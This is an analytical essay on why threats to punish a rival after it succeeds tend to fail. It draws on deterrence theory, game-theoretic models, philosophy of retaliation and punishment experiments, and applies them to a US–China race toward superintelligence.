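# Threats to punish a rival whose success would remove the means or the will to punish

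## Punishment that comes only after the rival has succeeded

Suppose a government threatens to fire missiles at a neighbouring state if that state completes a defence system able to shoot them down. Under this threat, the government would fire only once its missiles could no longer get through. The neighbour's leaders can foresee this, so the threat gives them a reason to finish quickly and very little reason to stop.

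Deterrence theory studies how to discourage rivals from acts they might otherwise choose. Governments have long threatened to punish acts after the event, and many such threats work. A threat is less likely to work when the act's success would take away the punisher's means or reason to punish. This problem has become more pressing because the United States and China are competing to build more capable AI, and some analysts expect the winner to be able to ignore the loser's threats.

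### Denial, punishment and credibility

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the distinction the field still uses between deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens penalties for whoever does it, even if the act succeeds. The terms go back at least to a Princeton research monograph of January 1959 titled "Deterrence by Denial and Punishment", which Yamashita draws on in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, traces them to an article Snyder published in 1960. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, sought to combine deterrence and defence in a single framework for decisions about security policy.

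Snyder had Cold War Europe in mind, where denial meant armies that could stop an invader from taking ground and punishment meant nuclear weapons. Snyder warned that no absolutely sharp line separates the two. An army that blocks an invasion also kills invaders, which is itself a form of punishment.

The threatened party has to believe the threat, and credibility is the degree to which it does. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, splits credibility into capacity and will. Capacity, which the essay calls "capability", is the punisher's physical and economic ability to carry out the punishment. Will is the punisher's readiness to do so when the time comes, given what it would suffer in return.

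The political scientist Alexander George put the aggressor's reckoning into an inequality, which Yamashita uses to compare denial with punishment. Deterrence is likely to hold when the aggressor accepts that

$$p(C+R) > (1-p)B$$

Here $p$ is the probability of retaliation, $C$ the aggressor's cost, $R$ the damage it expects to suffer, and $B$ the benefit of the attack. In Yamashita's account, punishment generally has a low $p$ and a high $R$, while denial has a high $p$ and a low $R$. A state that threatens enormous destruction is likely to hesitate before causing it, especially if the other side can respond in kind.

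The right-hand side counts the benefit only when nobody retaliates, which assumes that retaliation always takes the prize away. That assumption fits denial, but not a punishment that hurts the aggressor and leaves it with the prize. In that case the aggressor has $B$ whether or not it is punished, so the threat deters only if $p(C+R) > B$, which is a harder condition to meet. If the aggressor also expects its own success to push $p$ close to zero, the size of $C$ and $R$ hardly matters, even when the threat is total ruin.

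### Threats against attempts and threats against outcomes

Snyder's distinction concerns the kind of loss the rival faces, not when the threat has to be carried out. A threat against an attempt has to be carried out while the rival is still trying, but a threat against an outcome only once the rival has what it wanted.

Denial has to happen before the rival succeeds, but punishment can come before or after. In the missile-defence case, the government might impose trade sanctions on the day its neighbour starts building the radar. The sanctions would be punishment because they would do nothing to stop the building work, but the government would impose them with its strength intact. Firing missiles on completion, as announced, would also be punishment, but the government would have to do it after its neighbour's success had changed the situation. MIRI's definition of punishment requires that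 the rival end up worse off even if its act succeeds. This condition creates the weakness, because it commits the punisher to acting from whatever position the rival's success leaves it in.

Gallagher, in *State of Deterrence by Denial*, writes that punishment responds after the fact, while denial works against the aggression in close to real time. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, adds that theorists of coercion tend to prefer denial partly because its forces remain useful for winning the war if deterrence fails. Forces meant only for punishment are much less useful for this once the rival has what it wanted.

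Threatening to punish the attempt has its own drawbacks. The punisher needs a red line, an act or threshold that triggers its response, and must be able to see the rival cross it in time. It may also have to launch a preventive attack, which means attacking a rival that has done no harm yet to stop it from becoming stronger later. MIRI points out that a rival can advance in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. If the punisher notices the crossing too late, or argues too long over whether it happened, its threat to punish an attempt becomes a threat to punish the outcome, even though no one chose that.

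Choosing between the two therefore partly means choosing which difficulty to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, choose to respond to the attempt. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects before completion. They reply to critics who compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence by saying that it does not depend on retaliation.

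### How success removes the means

A successful rival can take away the punisher's capacity in several ways. It can destroy the punisher's forces. It can kill the leaders who would give the order, or cut them off from the people who would obey it, which strategists call a decapitation strike. It can break into the computers and communications on which the forces depend; MIRI's example is a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Or, as with the missile shield, it can leave every weapon in working order but useless. Economic sanctions also lose their effect if the rival's success means it no longer needs the punisher's trade.

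In the 1950s, supporters of "minimum deterrence" held that if the United States could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it mattered little whether the Soviets had 5,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) presented the opposing view of the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who judged a deterrent by how much of it would survive an enemy's first strike. If that strike could destroy all 500 bombs on the ground, the United States could not use them to punish the attack they were meant to prevent.

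### How success removes the will

A punisher that still has all its weapons may not use them, because punishing no longer restores anything. Bombing a half-built reactor stops the reactor, but bombing the same country's cities ten years later, when it has its weapons and knows how to make more, does little to set back the weapons programme. The attack would harm the punisher too and recover nothing it had lost. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot convince others that it will later do something it will then have no reason to do.

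Fear of retaliation can have the same effect, and NATO faced this problem for decades. The alliance's ground forces in Europe were much weaker than the Soviet Union's, so it relied on the American threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. As Yamashita recounts, Europeans began to doubt the threat once the Soviet Union could strike the American mainland. The United States still had its bombs, but using them now risked a Soviet attack on its own territory, and destroying Soviet cities would not have freed a Western Europe that Soviet troops already occupied. The political scientist Robert Jervis, borrowing from the American official Paul Nitze, described the danger as Soviet retaliatory forces that would "deter our deterrent". As one remedy, Snyder considered stationing American troops on the border as a tripwire, so that an invasion would immediately involve the United States.

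Gallagher likewise argues that the growing military power of China and Russia may now make punishment unappealing to American leaders, and that rivals who realize this may stop believing the threat, particularly where punishment would mean using nuclear weapons.

The loss of means and the loss of will also reinforce each other. A state that has lost most of its forces may still be able to hurt its rival, but no longer to limit what the rival does next. Using its remaining forces would use up its last protection for the sake of revenge. An attacker therefore doesn't need to destroy all of the victim's forces to avoid punishment, if it can leave the victim with enough to lose.

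### Why states believe in nuclear retaliation

A threat can deter even if the punishment would come late, as the long survival of nuclear deterrence shows. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treated second-strike capability as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence, and noted how hard states have found it to impose their preferences on nuclear-armed rivals.

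States believe threats of nuclear retaliation because the weapons that would carry them out are protected. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) states that each side's weapons must be able to survive the other's first attack. An attacker could destroy every large city in the victim's territory and still face the victim's surviving missiles. The missile shield in the opening case would block those missiles, so the threat to retaliate once it works is empty, unlike the threat to retaliate for an attack on cities.

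The will to punish is harder to explain. A government whose country lies in ruins recovers nothing by ruining another, so its commitment problem is about as severe as possible. George's inequality offers part of an answer, since $R$ is so large that even a modest $p$ may be enough. Another part is that nuclear states, as Zilincik describes, deliberately reduce their own freedom of action to make their threats more believable. An arrangement that makes a later action automatic, or penalizes failing to take it, is a commitment device. Such devices don't help a state that has lost its weapons.

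### Why a bid for superintelligence sharpens the problem

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer prevent its holder from getting what it wants. By this definition, if a rival could still carry out a punishment severe enough to change the holder's mind, the holder would not have the advantage.

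Whether superintelligence would bring such an advantage is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They emphasize speed more than any particular weapon, because the leading state could invent and field new weapons faster than others could respond. During the Cold War, each side knew roughly what a first strike would look like and could hide or harden its forces against it, but a state facing a rival with superintelligence would have to protect its means of punishment against attacks that nobody on its side had thought of.

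The will to punish would also weaken. The rival's reply could be worse than anything it was able to threaten before, and destroying some of its computers might not undo its lead. Governments sometimes punish at a loss to make their later threats believable, but a permanent advantage for one side would leave few later occasions for threats. The rival's potential gain is also enormous. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including credible capability, credible will and a cost greater than the rival's potential gain. A bid for superintelligence puts all three in doubt. In Lawfare in March 2025, Goldstein and Salib compare the success of second-strike deterrence with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) that many people describe as winner-takes-all.

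The rival might also build the system and then lose control of it. Punishment would do nothing about the AI, and would fall on a government that is itself among the victims.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, accepts that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike, and so would hold something like a veto over the rival's threat. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that would let one state impose its will on everyone else. If so, the veto would rarely be complete, and the trailing state would have years to repair its defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build on the nuclear precedent and urge the United States to invest in resilience and in ways to counter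 a rival's AI-enabled forces. Their advice makes most sense if the gap opens slowly, because after an abrupt jump a government might not learn which of its defences mattered until they had failed.

### What evidence can test each half

Few kinds of evidence bear on both the capacity and the will to punish. Game theory mostly concerns will, since game theorists usually take the punisher's means as given and ask whether punishing would still be worthwhile after the rival has moved. Laboratory experiments test will directly, because participants can always punish. War games mainly add the judgement of people who know the weapons. The record of seized territory also bears chiefly on will, since a state that loses an island or a province usually still has most of its armed forces.

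Strikes on leaders and command systems test a state's capacity to punish, as do the arrangements states have made to retaliate despite such strikes. Technical assessments of what an AI lead could do to submarines, missiles and communications concern only capacity, and they have to estimate the effects of a lead that no state has yet had. Attacks on unfinished nuclear projects are harder to classify. The decision to attack before a project was finished suggests that governments doubted their ability or their willingness to deal with the outcome, but the attacks alone do not show which.

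## What game theory says about punishing after the fact

Game theorists analyse a threat by starting from the moment when the punisher would have to carry it out. They work out what the punisher would prefer to do then, assume that the rival can work this out too, and use that to predict how the rival will behave now. By this reasoning, a rival has no reason to fear many threats, because the punisher would not want to carry them out when the time came.

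The German economist Reinhard Selten formalized the idea in 1965. The usual solution in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Such a set can include empty threats. Suppose a government threatens ruinous retaliation and its rival does not attack. The rival could not do better by attacking, since the retaliation would ruin it, and the government could not do better by dropping a plan it never has to carry out. Selten required the strategies to form an equilibrium in every "subgame" as well, meaning the rest of the game from any point the players could reach, including points they don't expect to reach. A solution that meets this requirement is *subgame perfect*. The threatened retaliation fails the test if the government, once attacked, would do better by not retaliating.

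### A threat in numbers

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to go after a prize worth 10 to it, and staying put is worth 0. The full punishment would leave it with the prize but reduce its payoff by 15, and it thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the punisher will act. The expected loss is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which is more than 10, so the rival stays put.

Now let the rival's success destroy some of the punisher's forces, and let the damage they can do shrink in proportion. If a share $k$ of the punisher's capacity survives, the threat deters only when

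$$0.9 \times 15k > 10$$

which means that $k$ must be above about 0.74. The punisher can lose a quarter of its capacity and still deter, but once capacity falls below 74% the threat stops working. The chance of punishment has a floor too. With all its capacity intact, the punisher deters as long as the rival puts that chance above two-thirds. When both fall together, their product has to stay above two-thirds, so moderate losses on each side can add up to failure, as the third row shows.

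| After the rival's success | Chance of punishment | Capacity left | Expected cost to rival | Rival's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0.9 | 100% | 13.5 | −3.5 |
| Forces damaged | 0.9 | 70% | 9.45 | +0.55 |
| Forces damaged, leaders hesitant | 0.8 | 80% | 9.6 | +0.4 |
| Forces intact, no wish to punish | 0 | 100% | 0 | +10 |

The proportional rule overstates how much a nuclear threat weakens as the punisher loses weapons. If a tenth of the arsenal is enough to inflict the full 15, the punisher can lose nine-tenths of it before the threat weakens. The rule fits sanctions or conventional bombing better, because half the effort does roughly half the harm.

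To explain the last row, we need to show where the 0.9 comes from. Suppose punishing is worth 4 to the punisher, because it satisfies an angry public and warns other states. Before the rival succeeds, punishing also does the punisher 1 unit of harm, leaving it 3 better off than if it did nothing. Afterwards the rival can hit back much harder, so the harm rises to 6 and punishing leaves the punisher 2 worse off. The rival can work out that the punisher would willingly punish it now but not after it succeeds. The chance of punishment therefore drops to zero and the 13.5 disappears, even though every weapon still works. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the rival goes ahead and the punisher does nothing.

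In practice the rival seldom knows the punisher's payoffs exactly. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the punisher values punishing at more than 6, its expected loss is 10.5 and the threat is just enough to deter it. The 0.9 is best read as the same kind of guess about what sort of government the rival faces.

The punisher could instead threaten to punish the attempt. It would want to carry out that threat, because punishing early leaves it 3 better off, but it has to notice the attempt in time. If it does so with probability $q$, the rival's expected loss is $13.5q$, and the threat deters only when $q$ is above 74%. This threat requires as much of the punisher's intelligence services as a threat to punish success requires of its surviving forces.

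### Denial in the same numbers

Suppose now that the punisher gives up on hurting the rival and tries to make the attempt fail. The rival has to spend 2 on the attempt, which it cannot get back. If sabotage works with probability $s$, the rival can expect

$$10(1-s) - 2$$

and this is negative only when $s$ is above 0.8. Sabotage that works three times in four would not deter. The bar rises with the prize, so if success were worth 100 and the attempt still cost 2, sabotage would have to work more than 98% of the time. That is bad news for anyone who hopes to deter a bid for an enormous prize through denial alone, unless the bid is also very expensive.

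A rival can also try again. If every new attempt costs another 2, sabotage still has to work 80% of the time to deter it, because an attempt that isn't worth making once isn't worth repeating. But sabotage usually destroys equipment, not knowledge, so rebuilding may cost less. If it costs only 1, a rival that keeps trying until it succeeds will spend 2 plus an average of $s/(1-s)$ on rebuilding. That total exceeds 10 only if sabotage works more than about 89% of the time.

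The punisher can combine sabotage with an early penalty. Sabotage that works half the time leaves the rival expecting a net gain of 3, which an early penalty with an expected loss above 3 would eliminate. A threat of sabotage is also more credible than a threat of late punishment, because the saboteur can still prevent a loss. If the punisher would lose 8 when the rival succeeds, sabotage that works 80% of the time reduces the punisher's expected loss by 6.4.

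However, credible sabotage doesn't necessarily make relations between rivals calm. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Root then added AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each made the competition less stable. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root included dangers that build up for everyone, such as loss of control over the AI.

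### Why a weakening state may attack first

A punisher that expects to lose 2 by punishing tomorrow and to gain 3 by punishing today has a reason to start a fight now. Political scientists have built a theory of war on this kind of reasoning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments fight at all, since war destroys things and there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer. Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fail to reach one. They may hide their strength or resolve and bluff about it, or they may agree on the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

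Fearon illustrates the second problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier because strategies such as tit-for-tat punish a cheat in the next round. They don't help the gunslingers, because the victim would be dead by then and unable to punish the cheat.

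In Fearon's model of preventive war, one state expects to grow stronger and then demand more, and it cannot commit now to hold back later. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" when the balance has shifted, not necessarily a later invasion. The declining state also cannot commit to fight later rather than give in to the larger demands. If it could, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would have no reason to attack now. So in this model the war happens because a threat of later resistance is not believable.

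Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone would have known that a stronger Russia could ignore the promise. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, put a size on the shift in power that leads to war. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be what each state could secure for itself by fighting, $B$ the total value of everything there is to divide, now and later, and $\delta$ the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one. When state 1 is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down if

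$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

The left side is the growth in what state 1 can take by force, and the right side is what the two states would together save by not fighting. For patient states in a dispute over territory, this reduces to $\Delta(1-d) > d$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning a war and $d$ is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of victory is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, which fits the caution of states that face a nuclear war. But if an attack destroys only 5%, a shift of just over five points is enough. Methods that destroy little and kill no one, such as cyber sabotage, therefore make early attacks much more tempting.

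The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which states bargain over land that is itself a source of military strength. If each small piece of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, the two sides never fight. The stronger state makes a long series of small demands, each of which the other is just willing to accept. They fight only when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would make the odds jump, and in Powell's version of the model the jump has to be at least $d/(1-d)$. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, this suggests that the trailing state would give way at each step and might never find one worth fighting over.

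Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected in *The Armed Peace* that this account does not specify how fighting would solve the problem that caused the war. They modelled war as a sequence of battles with chances to settle in between. Since both sides want to settle as soon as possible, neither can credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack. The attacker therefore expects a short war with fairly small losses, which makes attacking attractive, and mutual deterrence fails.

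*Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a LessWrong post, applied Fearon's article to superintelligence and concluded that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state achieves it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), a collection of papers by experts in AI, international relations and national security, also covers the sources of instability in an AGI race, among other subjects.

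### Taking the prize before the other side can prepare

A challenger may also act early because its target could prepare. In 2016 the political scientist Ahmer Tarar published a formal model of the military fait accompli. Hastey's *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* defines this tactic as a limited, unilateral military revision of the status quo. According to Jackson's *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (2016), Tarar argues that it results from a commitment problem on the defender's side. The challenger does not believe that the defender will refrain from military preparations that would make a later seizure difficult or impossible.

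Suppose a state wants an undefended island and would be willing to negotiate for it. The defender could land troops and missiles there during the talks, and it can't convincingly promise not to. The challenger's best chance is now, so it takes the island. Deterrence fails here partly because the defender can't make a believable promise of restraint, whereas the punisher in the numerical example failed because its threat wasn't believable. Making a late threat more believable would help that punisher, but the island's defender also needs a way to reassure its opponent while they negotiate, or a garrison on the island before the dispute begins.

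Once the challenger has the island, the defender faces the other problem too. Jackson quotes the political scientist Oran Young's description of the fait accompli as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate" or stand down. Hastey adds that the tactic, unlike a coercive threat, succeeds if the target does nothing. In the example above, the defender would have lost 1 by acting earlier and now loses 6 by acting. The theory is still young. When Hastey wrote in 2020, only one peer-reviewed formal study was devoted mainly to the military fait accompli, and Hastey's own model extended the analysis to rising powers.

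### First strikes and the race for general AI

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025 and which Tan revised in May 2026, compares a nuclear standoff with the race to build AGI. For the nuclear case, Tan asks how valuable the prize must be before a first strike is worthwhile, and arrives at the threshold

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

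Here $V^*$ is the smallest prize that would tempt the attacker, $I$ is the loss it takes from striking whatever the outcome, $D$ is the damage it suffers if the victim retaliates, and $\pi$ is the chance that the strike destroys the victim's arsenal before it can be used. The formula comes from setting the attacker's expected gain, $\pi V$, equal to its expected losses, $(1-\pi)D + I$.

With $I = 2$ and $D = 15$, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than 3.9. At a 50% chance, the prize must be worth more than 19. An attacker that wants a prize worth 10 will strike only if its chance of success is above 68%. Greater destruction also raises the prize needed to justify a strike. If $D$ is 150, the prize must be worth more than 18.9 even at a 90% chance of success. Under mutual assured destruction, the victim uses both effects to deter an attack, keeping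 the chance of success $\pi$ low and the destruction $D$ high.

Like George's inequality, Tan's formula assumes that an attacker who suffers retaliation also loses the prize. If the attacker would keep the prize despite retaliation, the prize needed to make a strike worthwhile at a 50% success rate falls from 19 to 9.5, so the prize of 10 is now enough.

In the AGI race Tan gives $\pi$ and $D$ new meanings. Now $\pi$ is the chance that the new AI is aligned, so that it does what its makers intend, and $D$ is the cost to each side of a global catastrophe if it is not. The second mover's share of the prize is $S$. The state that deploys first can expect

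$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

and the state that waits can expect

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The catastrophe would harm a state that waited as much as one that deployed, so it appears in the payoffs for both choices. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point at which a state would rather deploy than wait, $D$ cancels out, leaving a threshold of $I/((1-2S)\pi)$. Greater danger therefore does not slow the race.

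With the earlier numbers ($I = 2$, $D = 15$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $S = 0$), a prize above 4 is enough to make each state want to deploy before the other, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 19. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a prize of 10, the state that deploys first expects to lose 4.5 and the state that waits expects to lose 7.5, so both hurry to deploy, even though each would prefer that neither did. The region widens as the catastrophe gets larger.

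Tan concludes that the AGI race, unlike the nuclear standoff, has no credible threat of a second strike. This conclusion depends on the assumption that $S$ is close to zero because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. But in the example, a state that expected to keep 30% of the prize by waiting would be indifferent between waiting and deploying first, and a state that expected to keep more would prefer to wait.

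In Tan's formulas, $S$ is a share of the prize, but Tan also uses it to support the claim that the loser could no longer strike back. Yet a country might gain nothing from its rival's AI and still have missile submarines at sea. Suppose the loser could impose the familiar cost of 15 on a successful winner, with probability 0.9. Only the winner bears that cost, so it doesn't cancel out, and the threshold for deploying first rises from 4 to 17.5. A prize of 10 would no longer be large enough to make either side race. Tan's model therefore shows what follows if an AI lead would disarm the trailing state, but whether it would is a technical question that the model doesn't settle.

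Tan's remedies also deal with the difficulty of punishing late. One is private liability, under which a developer posts a large bond before deployment and forfeits it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan argues that the payment and its trigger must come before any catastrophe, because afterwards there might be nobody left to pay or collect. Removing the suicide region entirely would take a bond of $2D$, twice each side's loss from a global catastrophe, and Tan accepts that no company or state could post that much. A smaller bond would still raise the threshold, though Tan concedes that a developer might willingly forfeit it for total dominance.

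The other remedy is an agreement to share the prize, which would raise $S$. Fearon's objection applies to this remedy, because a winner with a decisive advantage would have no reason to honour the agreement.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose whether to proceed cautiously or accelerate. The first to reach AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$. A cautious country facing an accelerating one still reaches AGI first with probability $x < 0.5$. If $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, the expected gain from accelerating alone, is larger than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. Otherwise, mutual caution is also an equilibrium, and the countries only have to coordinate on it.

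In these terms, Tan's situation has a prize of 10, nothing for the loser and an expected shared loss of 7.5. If $x$ is 0.2, a country that speeds up alone gains 3 but loses 7.5, so mutual caution is stable. The shared loss is enough to hold the countries back here, though it has no effect in Tan's race, because Abraham and colleagues let the countries avoid it if both hold back. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so waiting leaves the danger unchanged. According to Tan, the earlier model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's own describes a race already under way. Both models are consistent with their assumptions, and the disagreement is over how far the race has gone and whether a government could still influence its rival by slowing down.

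Others also dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other to do so. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, disputes the popular argument that a country must build AGI because its rivals will.

Abraham and colleagues also considered the case where the countries choose repeatedly. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, cooperation fails in every round. Both countries cheat in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If the countries don't know when the game will end, patient ones can cooperate, because each can punish the other later. But in every round there is some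 chance that AGI arrives and ends the game, and if it arrives in the round when a country first cheats, the other never gets to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easiest to sustain when that chance is small and the steady returns from cautious development are better than those from mutual acceleration. Threats of later punishment would therefore become less effective as AGI came to seem closer.

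### Whether a failed threat is worth carrying out

All these models share the assumption that a rational punisher considers only future consequences and picks the best option it still has, whatever it announced earlier. Some philosophers have questioned whether rationality requires this.

Gregory Kavka set out the problem in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" in 1978. He imagined a leader who can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, when retaliating would kill a great many innocent people and achieve nothing. Forming the intention seems right because it will probably save lives on both sides, but carrying it out would be wrong. Kavka concluded that a good and rational leader might be unable to form the intention, since people can't sincerely intend something they know they will have overwhelming reason not to do. Such a leader might have to become a worse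 person to protect everyone. Kavka's main concern was morality, but a leader who cares only about the national interest faces the same difficulty.

David Gauthier argued in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) that the difficulty disappears if people judge whole policies instead of separate acts. In the numerical example, the punisher loses 8 if the rival succeeds and a further 2 if it then punishes the rival. Without a policy of retaliation, the rival goes ahead and the punisher loses 8. With one, the punisher loses 10 if the policy fails to deter and nothing if it works, so the policy is the better choice as long as it fails less than 80% of the time. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt the policy, it is also rational to follow it when it fails to deter. A government that would change its mind at that point never had the policy and could not have been protected by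 it.

David Lewis and Derek Parfit, both writing in the same year, agreed that it could be rational to become the sort of person who retaliates, but denied that this made the retaliation itself rational. Parfit borrowed a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is a clever move, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. In a later paper, "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier largely accepted this criticism. He now thought it rational to follow a plan only if doing so left the agent better off than never having adopted it. Keeping a promise to someone who has already helped usually passes this test. Carrying out a failed threat does not, since a punisher who had never made the threat would have lost 8 instead of 10.

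The critics seem to have the better argument about the act itself. When the time comes to punish, the punisher is 2 better off doing nothing, and its threat has already failed to protect it. But a rival only has to predict what a particular government will do, and leaders who sincerely hold Gauthier's original view, or who are furious, may retaliate whether or not a philosopher would approve. Experiments can test whether people punish at a loss.

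### Tying one's hands and leaving something to chance

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which shaped the modern study of threats, that a punisher that will not want to act later can bind itself now with a commitment device. Similarly, an army that burns the bridge behind it no longer needs to promise that it will not retreat.

The mildest way to make a punisher follow through is to attach a penalty to doing nothing. In the example, punishing after the fact leaves the punisher 2 worse off, so any penalty above 2 for failing to punish would change its decision. Fearon lists ways governments expose themselves to such penalties, including signing alliance treaties, stationing troops abroad and making public commitments that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. Mobilizing an army is another. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that for a military threat to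 work, the opponent must believe force is likely enough and fighting must be unpleasant enough, which are roughly the tests of will and capacity. Slantchev finds that mobilization can meet both conditions, but it is expensive, and a government may decide that fighting would be easier.

The most extreme way to make the threat credible is to remove the punisher's choice, with a machine that retaliates when it detects an attack. The rival then faces a certain loss of 15 for a gain of 10. Some states have built systems that go part of the way towards this. The rival has to know about the machine before deciding whether to attack, and the machine has to retaliate after an attack and at no other time. If it also fires by mistake with probability $e$ when the rival has done nothing, attacking adds only $15(1-e)$ to the rival's expected loss. When $e$ is above one in three, that is less than the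 gain of 10, and the machine stops deterring. Even an error rate far below that would give the punisher an intolerable risk of starting a war by accident.

Schelling's other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still take a step that makes one slightly more likely, because once armies are fighting nobody fully controls what happens next. Even a small risk can deter, because the war would be so destructive. If the rival would lose 500 in a war, a risk above 2% is enough to outweigh a prize of 10. This threat can be believable even when a threat to start a war deliberately is not, because no leader has to choose the war.

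The punisher shares the risk, though, which limits this method. If it would also lose 500 in a war, it will accept a risk of up to 1.6% to avoid losing 8, which is not enough to deter this rival. It would need to care more about the prize, as states often do about their own territory. Once the rival has succeeded and can't be made to give the prize back, the punisher gains only 4 from punishing, and would risk no more than 0.8% for that. Leaving things to chance therefore works much better when the rival's own move creates the risk, as when an invader runs into troops stationed on a border, than when the punisher has to create it afterwards.

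In Schram's formal model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, investing in conventional forces changes both the balance of power and how long a war would last, which in turn affects the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. Schram finds that states that take this risk into account may need larger conventional forces to deter than they otherwise would.

Schelling's method also relies on the rival being unable to control events once they begin. A rival that expected to disable its opponent's forces in a single move, before any fighting could spread, would see little risk.

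## Experiments and war games on the willingness to punish

Economists have observed in laboratories for decades that people often pay to punish others even when they gain nothing by it, contrary to the predictions of the models in the previous section. It is less clear whether people still punish when their punishment has become weak or when the offender can retaliate. Experimenters have tested both cases, mostly on students playing for small sums.

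### Destroying income to spite a taker

In *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment*, Bosman and van Winden (2002) had players earn money in a task and then paired them for a "power-to-take" game. One player, the taker, announced what share of the other player's income the taker would claim. The other, the responder, could then destroy any part of the responder's own income, and the taker received the announced share of whatever was left.

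Suppose the responder has earned 20 and the taker claims 70%. A responder who does nothing keeps 6, while one who destroys everything gives up that 6 to deprive the taker of 14. Someone who cared only about money would keep the 6, but some responders destroyed everything. Bosman and van Winden found that higher claims made responders angrier, that negative emotions drove the destruction, and that responders with very strong feelings tended to destroy everything.

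This experiment tests the will to punish, but its rules favour the punisher in two ways. First, revenge costs the responder less as the taker claims more. At a claim of 50%, it costs both players the same amount, while at 90% the responder gives up 2 to deprive the taker of 18. A rival that has won a lasting advantage would instead make punishment harder. Second, the responder acts before the money changes hands and can destroy the prize itself, whereas a government that punishes after a rival's success usually has to leave the rival in possession of what it won.

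### Paying to punish strangers

In a public-goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Each member does best by paying nothing while the others pay. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let members pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Members punished free riders heavily, and more so the further they fell short of the group's standard.

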